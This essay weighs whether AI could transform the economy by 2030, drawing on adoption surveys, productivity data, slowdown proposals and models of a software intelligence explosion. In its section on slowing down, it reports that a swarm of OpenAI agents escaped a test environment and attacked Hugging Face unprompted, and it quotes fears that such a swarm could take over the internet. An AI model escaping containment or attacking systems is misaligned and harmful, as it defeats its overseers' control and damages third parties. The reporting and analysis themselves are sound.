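Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the whole expansion, and leave out robots that help build more robots. A superintelligence might find faster methods, but it would have to arrive early enough for its factories to open before the end of 2030. Robots are therefore very unlikely to replace most manual labour within four years, so any transformation by then would have to come mainly from cognitive work.

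## Does AI have to be widely adopted first?

AI can do cognitive work without robots, but it changes the economy only where companies and public bodies hand work over to it. People who think four years is too short point out that earlier technologies of similar importance took decades to be widely adopted, and that AI has so far had little effect on the economy as a whole.

Economists use the term "general-purpose technologies" for inventions such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that such a technology spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to many related inventions. They think AI already does all three and will probably raise productivity a great deal, but they are very unsure when.

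### How electricity changed the factory

Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. In 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity began rising rapidly in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's station opened. The economic historian Paul David made this example famous in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had not yet raised productivity.

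A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Builders made these factories several storeys high to keep every machine close to the engine. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the engine with a large electric motor, kept the shafts and belts, and saved only a little money.

The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to pay for one. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories.

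"Adoption" can therefore mean at least four different things.

| Stage | Electricity in a factory | AI in an office |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The factory can buy electricity | Staff can open a chatbot |
| Use | Electricity runs the lights and a few motors | Some staff draft emails with AI |
| Reliance | Production stops in a power cut | The company misses deadlines when the AI is down |
| Reorganisation | The owner builds a new factory around electric motors | The company redesigns its jobs around what AI can do |

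Most of the productivity gain comes with reorganisation, so decades can pass between first use and visible growth. The 40-year lag for electric motors doesn't carry over to AI, though. Offices don't need new buildings to use AI, and most already have internet access. AI can also help to plan the reorganisation, which electric motors couldn't do.

### Who uses AI, and how much

More than a billion people use AI four years after the release of ChatGPT. That figure measures how many people have access to AI and use it at least a little, so it counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week the same as a programmer who runs ten agents all day.

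Surveys of AI use at work give very different answers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025: one of businesses by the Census Bureau, one of workers and one of senior executives. The table adds newer or broader figures from four other sources: *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026); *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Census working paper, 2026); *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026); and *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026).

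| What the survey counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American businesses that use AI | 18% | December 2025 | Allen |
| The same, a year later | 25% | Late 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| American businesses that use AI, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| American workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
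| American workers at firms whose executives report using AI | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia that use AI | 69% | Early 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Small businesses in a Goldman Sachs training programme that use AI | 86% | August 2026 | The Tribune |

Allen thinks firm size is probably the main reason for the gap between 18% and 78%, but most of the gap must have other causes, because weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%. The figure rises because large firms use AI most and employ the most people. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. Allen also suggests that people who answer the Census survey may think only substantial use counts, and that executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI. The 86% is a poor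 guide to small businesses in general, because owners who sign up for a training programme are probably keener than most.

The Census series is the best for following change. The share of businesses using AI rose from 18% to 25% in about a year, and 28% expect to be using it within six months. According to Lichtenberg, adoption is now 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted half a year ago. Adoption is growing quickly for a new technology, but it is far from universal.

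Most people who use AI at work don't use it much. Allen reports that 12% of American workers used generative AI every day in November 2025. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the executives they surveyed used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Hours of use are becoming a worse measure as agents improve, because an agent can work all night on an instruction that took five minutes to write.

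There is even less sign that firms are reorganising their work around AI. In a summary of the Census research, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds use it only to help people with tasks, not to replace any. Among the firms that have replaced tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number. In the Goldman Sachs programme, where nearly everyone uses AI, only 15% of businesses have fully integrated it into their main operations. Most American offices seem to be at the stage factories were at when they had installed electric motors but still ran their machines from the old shafts.

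### Revenue, productivity and jobs

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than usage, since customers have to pay. Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Growth has since slowed, as Patel pointed out to Christiano in November. Revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain, because competition can keep prices far below the value of the work, and some customers are paying for experiments they will later abandon.

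Output per hour worked in American businesses rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures vary a lot and are often wrong at first. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that a single revision raised the second quarter's growth from 1.4% to 2.1%.

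Over a longer period, productivity growth has risen, from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.2% a year since late 2019. But most of the improvement came before generative AI was in wide use, and Carollo and colleagues attribute it mainly to other causes. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their own firms over three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, which is less than 0.5% a year. Executives have no special skill at forecasting AI, but they would have to order any reorganisation, and few seem to be planning a large one.

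The job figures are similar. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, which is close to zero for a country that size. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) gives monthly counts, from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, of job cuts that employers blamed on AI. The count fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. It totaled 142,393 over the first 11 months of the year. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.6 million people a month, so AI accounts for less than 1% of the total by this measure.

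Such counts can be too low because they miss companies that simply stop hiring, or too high because they include companies that blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Unemployment is an even less precise measure, since people who lose work to AI may find worse jobs or stop looking. A technology can also transform an economy without raising unemployment, as electricity did.

A few industries have also changed much more than the average. In The Tribune's *Only four countries lead global AI adoption by 20%*, Goldman Sachs estimates that call-centre employment is 39% below its earlier trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany. Some of those jobs may have moved abroad, but this is still some evidence that employers can make changes within a few years when a tool fits the work and mistakes do little harm.

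Building data centres has affected employment more visibly than using AI has. Lichtenberg reports that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. A boom in building things that people don't yet fully use would fit either the early years of a general-purpose technology or a bubble.

All these figures support the view that AI had not transformed the economy by late 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2030, because most of them measure how firms used models much less capable than today's.

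### What slows adoption, and whether better AI would help

Better AI removes some causes of delay and hardly touches others.

Better models help most directly with unreliability. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds 90% of the time. Todd reports that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of programming tasks that take a person 14 hours, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about one hour. He estimated the two figures for its successor, Mythos, at 40 hours and 6 hours. If that is right, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time is growing at least as fast as the length they complete half the time. Many employers need a success rate much higher than 80%, though.

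More capable AI should also shorten the delay caused by old software, perhaps more than any other delay. Companies put off replacing their systems because programmers are expensive and nobody fully understands the old code. A team of agents that can write an operating system for under $1,000 makes replacement more affordable. Companies would still need time to move the data, retrain staff and make sure nothing breaks on the day of the switch.

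More reliable AI would only partly resolve the problem of liability. A hospital wants to know who will pay if an AI system harms a patient. Fewer mistakes mean fewer claims, but insurers set prices from past claims, which take years to accumulate, and courts need cases before they can settle who is responsible. An AI company could shorten this delay by promising to pay for its system's mistakes, which it would be more willing to do if the system rarely made any.

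Licensing depends even less on ability. *Lab vs. Life* mentions that GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but passing the exam did not entitle it to represent anyone in court. Only legislators and professional bodies can change that, but they can't easily prevent a licensed lawyer from using AI to handle five times as many clients and signing the results. Licensing therefore does more to keep the job reserved for people than to preserve the amount of work they do.

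Regulators can be slow to approve even an excellent safety-critical system, because they want evidence and rare failures take a long time to measure. Road accidents in the United States kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would take more than eight years to cover that distance, and a fleet of 30,000 would take about 100 days. Better AI makes the car more likely to pass, but it doesn't reduce the number of miles required. Larger trials shorten the wait, and simulations would too if regulators came to trust them.

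Resistance from workers, managers and customers could grow or shrink as AI improves. People may welcome a system that works well, but workers have more to fear from one that could do their whole job. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expect a 0.5% increase. If the executives are right, some of the resistance has not started yet. Competition encourages adoption despite resistance. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups and lightly regulated countries might adopt AI first and force everyone else to follow, as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws.

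None of these delays will obviously last more than four years, but together they make it unlikely that medicine, law, transport and government will all have reorganised around AI by the end of 2030. A transformation by then is more likely to come from rapid change in software, finance, research and other office work with few legal barriers.

### Slowing down on purpose

AI could also arrive later because people decide to delay it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to do so, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code,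 without being asked to.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, but he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

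Within hours, Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported their rival's call for an AI slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for something similar. The governments that would have to enforce a slowdown were much less supportive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

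Later that month, the White House and six AI companies nevertheless signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so a company that fell behind its competitors could drop out.

Companies have also delayed some of their own work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after the escape. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI also describes a pause in September, which it says hurt its competitive position. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and now waits 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones.

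Critics doubt that this matters much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original training date, so nobody can check the delay, and that the company kept releasing products throughout. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. That suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, but the rules it proposed in June would exempt most newcomers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending.

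Compulsory rules could have a larger effect. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law Amodei now wants, which includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors. Suppose a company produces such a model every six months, and each one depends on help from the last. A 90-day wait would stretch each cycle to nine months, so two years of progress would take three. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

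The American government already has some control over AI model releases. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Anthropic's customers lost access to the models for only 19 days, but the episode shows that the government can act quickly when it wants to.

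Slowdowns like these are good reasons to expect transformative AI somewhat later. If a slowdown added two years to the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027, leaving little time for it to affect the economy before the end of 2030. A longer or stricter slowdown could delay even the SAR until after 2030.

A delay that people choose is not evidence that AI cannot advance quickly. Ruling out transformation by 2030 because governments will prevent it is a forecast about politics, and a fairly risky one on present evidence. People can also reverse the decision. If companies kept building data centres during a pause, progress afterwards might be faster than if there had been no pause.

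### Where adoption matters and where it does not

Much of the disagreement about adoption is over what has to happen before AI changes the world. Hospitals, banks and shops have to use AI before it can produce economic growth, so the slow steps described here apply to that kind of change. A government could also weaken AI's effect by controlling releases.

Research inside AI companies doesn't have to wait for outside adoption, because a company can use a new model before any customer sees it. Controls on public release don't affect this internal use, which is presumably why Amodei's waiting period covers it. Outside adoption still matters indirectly, because customers' payments help cover the cost of chips, and lenders will not finance data centres indefinitely if those payments disappoint. Slow adoption could therefore leave AI research short of money, but only after a few years of bad results,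 and revenue has been growing several-fold a year.

Harm from AI may need even less adoption. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, and it did little damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one man's guess about systems that don't exist yet. But such a swarm would not need customers, licences or insurance, so it could do this damage even in a year when only a quarter of businesses used AI and productivity grew by 2%.

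## Would automated AI research accelerate itself?

A feedback loop in which AI improves AI doesn't have to speed up. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, but the industry has still needed many more researchers to keep chips improving at the same rate. If each improvement to AI is much harder to find than the last, fully automated research could be fast at first and then slow down.

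If superhuman AI researchers (SARs) could keep accelerating AI progress on the chips a company already has, the gradualist claim would be wrong about AI research, whatever happened in other fields. Forecasters call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

### A model of the loop

Most models of the loop adapt an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

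dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. At λ = 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

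While people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company hires. After full automation, each doubling of A lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L doubles too. The extra labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

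If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency after full automation takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before when r is 1.5, and about 1.35 times as long when r is 0.7.

| Improvement in software efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 25 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| 64 times | 7 years | 3 years | 22 months |
| About 1,000 times | 27 years | 5 years | 26 months |

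At r = 1.5, progress is ten times as fast after about 26 months as at the start. But after a year, efficiency has risen three- to fivefold in all three cases, so even a company with fully automated research might not know at first which case it was in.

In the r = 1.5 case, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 29 months, which nobody expects to happen in reality. The model is useful only until some limit it leaves out starts to slow progress.

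### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months. Some other kinds of AI improved faster and others slower. Image-recognition programs needed 1/44 as much compute to train in 2019 as in 2012, so their efficiency doubled every 16 months. Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1.

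Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced the estimates that forecasters now cite most, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis for Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above the threshold. The other two intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

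Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly AI progress would speed up after full automation. They average the results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace. On these assumptions, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge this, and hope that the data can determine the ratio of the exponents even though it can't determine each one separately. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, although a sudden supply of millions of automated researchers would probably make even the first doubling faster.

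Counting papers is also a poor way to measure effort. Language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so some of the effort behind language models appears in another field's count. The measure of output is no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency and had to assume it was constant.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. Each year, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the industry roughly tripled. They give compute about two thirds of the weight, because OpenAI spent more on research compute than on salaries. These figures imply an r of about 0.96. This method also has the problem of borrowed ideas, since OpenAI builds on academic work. Academic research has probably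 grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a value of 1, because they estimate that software efficiency, staff and chips have each tripled every year. The plausible estimates thus lie on both sides of the threshold, and some are almost exactly on it.

All of these estimates may also be too high or too low. Companies were adding compute throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on more chips. If so, the true r with fixed compute is lower than estimated. But r could be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat smarter AI as equivalent to more AI, although a thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has.

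### How much can researchers do without more compute?

The basic model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. To include them, economists combine labour and compute in a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, the measure that Jones and Tonetti apply to the whole economy. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts an upper limit on how fast research can go.

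With equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the original speed. The table shows how much research speeds up when only labour increases.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is the same as the one Amdahl's law gives when AI can't speed up half of the work. No feedback loop can exceed such a ceiling, because it limits the total gain from adding more or faster researchers.

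The ceiling also depends on how much weight compute gets. At an elasticity of 0.8, it falls from 16 times to about 5 times if compute gets two thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI.

An elasticity of 1 sets no ceiling, but it still weakens the loop because extra labour then counts only in proportion to its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill point out that if that share is a third, their estimates of r must be divided by three. The range then falls from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so the loop fades.

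If σ for AI research matches estimates from the rest of the economy, an explosion is unlikely. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, quotes an Epoch AI argument based on American manufacturing, where economists have put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. Davidson mentions other estimates, from roughly 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights on labour and capital, these imply that unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress by somewhere between 2 and 100 times.

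#### Two opposite results from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between people and compute in AI research itself, using figures on wages, staff, compute and the price of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company readily switches from people to compute when compute becomes cheaper, the two are good substitutes.

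Their first specification measures research compute directly and estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute and an explosion would be possible. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and its estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers would not speed up progress without more large experiments.

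The results differ because compute became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute halves and the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. In both specifications, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If research depends on compute itself, they were buying more of an input that had become cheap, which suggests that it could replace staff. If research depends on large experiments, they kept paying for an input whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they had no substitute for it.

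Neither number deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, one per company per year. It also lacks real data on research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, so the second specification relies on a quantity that never varies in the data. The ratio is also in doubt. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

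#### Do the experiments have to be large?

The two specifications differ in whether they assume researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, better software lets a company run both more AI researchers and more experiments on the same chips. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, better software doesn't relieve the shortage of chips for experiments, because it makes the experiments and the models more efficient by the same proportion.

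Davidson thinks small experiments will often be enough. He argues that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-full-size experiments anyone could run has fallen a lot. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but weaker evidence against a milder version, because the number of researchers was also growing quickly and may have hidden the effect.

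He also objects to borrowing estimates from manufacturing. Economists usually see the ratio of labour to capital change by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. Factories can't run cheaper trial versions of their production lines, as AI researchers can by training small models. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. A group of eight AI researchers guessed that if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, progress would be about six times as fast as if all were average.

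Davidson's own range for the elasticity is about 0.83 to 1, partly because he judges a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible after talking to researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. His estimate is informed, but researchers may be too optimistic about how much better they could do their own work. Even he gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software) 100,000-fold within a year.

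Ho and Whitfill propose using experiments to settle more of this question. A company could randomly give some research teams more compute than others and compare what they discover, or check how often a method that works on small models also works on large ones. Only companies with a great deal of compute can do the second test at full scale.

### Methods that work only at large scale

Fixed compute could also hold back progress even after researchers have found a good idea, because some innovations help large models much more than small ones. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of compute and fairly small gains otherwise.

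According to research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency in the initial training of language models has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If a company's progress with fixed compute resembled the slower rate, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r would fall by more than half, to between 0.5 and 0.8. That is a rough lower bound, because a leading company already has a lot of compute.

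Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how compute could limit the gains from better software with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either software quality or compute, whichever is lower. Say a company has 100 units of compute and software of quality 80, so its capability is 8,000. Raising software quality to 100 brings capability to 10,000, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company buys more chips. In this model, automated researchers could make major discoveries and have to wait years for the chips needed to use them.

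Real progress is probably somewhere in between, since many of companies' software improvements, such as removing waste from existing programs, help immediately on existing chips. But scale-dependence is a serious problem for any high estimate of r based on the past decade, when compute grew every year.

### Training runs and research that can't run in parallel

If training runs keep taking three months or more, a company can produce at most four new generations of models a year. To fit ten years of progress into one year, each generation would have to bring at least two and a half years' worth.

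Companies can get around this by continuing to improve one model after its initial training instead of starting again. They can also use better software to shorten the run. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company can either reproduce its old model in nine days instead of three months, or train a better model for the full three months and save no time. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use part of each gain to shorten training, leaving less for improving the model. This would slow the acceleration but not necessarily prevent it.

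Toby Ord examines this constraint in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), where he calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. A mathematical explosion, in which capability goes to infinity by a fixed date, is possible only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Each training run, experiment and design decision takes some time, so a real explosion would stop accelerating in this way once companies could no longer shorten the loop.

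This supports gradualism less than it may seem to, because Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, if every generation takes four months, and the first doubles AI's capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and the multiplier keeps doubling, capability rises 64-fold in the first year and about two-million-fold by the end of the second. A fixed generation time rules out only growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, and the argument over the next few years doesn't depend on growth that extreme.

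Some research steps must also happen in order. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many excellent researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The basic model has no such limit and allows for crowding only through λ. Although r determines whether progress accelerates, λ has a large effect on how soon anyone would notice. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1 in the earlier case, with r = 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, the loop still accelerates, but reaching ten times the original speed takes about 50 months instead of 26.

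### While people still do part of the work

All these calculations start when AI already does all AI research. Gradualists usually have in mind the period before that, when people still do the tasks AI can't. Models of partial automation suggest that progress can start to sustain its own acceleration during this period if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that all need doing. In this model, better technology lets a given amount of compute do more of the tasks AI can already perform, and it also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters more when human work is the bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI does its own tasks at almost no cost, halving the human share quadruples research effort, because people have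 half as many tasks to do and twice as many people can work on each.

Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the human share falls. In the example with r = 1.5 and λ = 1, progress would speed up before full automation if the human share halved at least once for every eightfold improvement in software. If it halved more slowly, progress would slow until AI could do the remaining work. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, so the human share would probably have to fall faster than this.

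#### How close today's systems are to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues turn the same idea into a test using the combined benchmark scores of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They multiply three quantities:

- **Returns to research:** how strongly software efficiency responds to research effort. They use 1.
- **Capabilities gained from software:** how much better AI becomes when software efficiency rises. They use 6.5, from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores.
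- **Help from better AI:** how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. Nobody has measured this directly.

For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the product must be above 1, so each ECI point must add at least 15% to research productivity (1 ÷ 6.5). One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. If switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, Anthropic would be at the threshold.

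Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each ECI point has actually raised productivity by at most about 9%. Studies in early 2025 found no clear benefit from AI, but in the spring of 2026 engineers at Anthropic reported that it made them four times as productive. The leading models gained 16 ECI points over roughly the same period, and a 9% increase for each point multiplies productivity by four. The 9% is a maximum because the engineers' figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and because making engineers four times as productive does not make the whole research process four times as productive.

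But 9% is an average, and the benefit has been growing. If it rose steadily from zero, it ended the period at about 18% per point, above the threshold. If productivity doubled rather than quadrupled, the benefit would have ended at about 9%, well below the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, falling to 11% if the returns to research are 1.4 and rising to 31% if they are 0.5. So we can't tell from this test whether AI companies have already crossed it. Better measurements from 2026 point to a stronger effect.

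#### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how acceleration could begin and then stop. AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of the development process than others. For example, it can quickly test whether a change makes a program run faster on a chip, but testing a new model design takes much longer. The parts that AI can't improve limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts are also near a limit, so a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

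They expect growth spurts, in which AI progress speeds up while AI does the work it is good at, then slows until AI can help with the rest. This would fit the gradualist claim if each spurt was small, but not if one lasted long enough to produce AI that could also remove the next bottleneck. For instance, a system that was only good at optimising benchmarks might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything else.

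#### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Automation outside AI companies can strengthen the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback combined outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years with full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere.

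Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, which weakens the argument that a few hard-to-automate tasks must keep progress gradual. But even if AI companies had fully automated software research today, a six-year process would end after 2030, although growth would become very rapid before the final year.

### How much progress could fit into one year?

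Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, combines most of these considerations in a forecast. They suppose that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour grows 900-fold while compute stays fixed. They then run many simulations with different assumptions.

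| Progress at the recent pace | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

About three years separated GPT-2 from the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that model from OpenAI's o3. Most people would consider an advance of either size within one year abrupt, especially if it started from AI that already matched expert researchers. Davidson and Houlden don't expect even 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

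They had to choose three main inputs:

- **Initial speed-up:** Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as soon as research is automated, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research:** r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This already includes an adjustment down for limited compute and another up for AI becoming smarter.
- **Distance to the limit:** Software can become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before no further improvement is possible. The returns fall as it approaches that point.

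Davidson and Houlden's median r is two to three times the 0.4 to 0.6 that Ho and Whitfill get after adjusting for compute. Much of the gap must come from the value Davidson and Houlden place on smarter researchers, and there is little data on that value.

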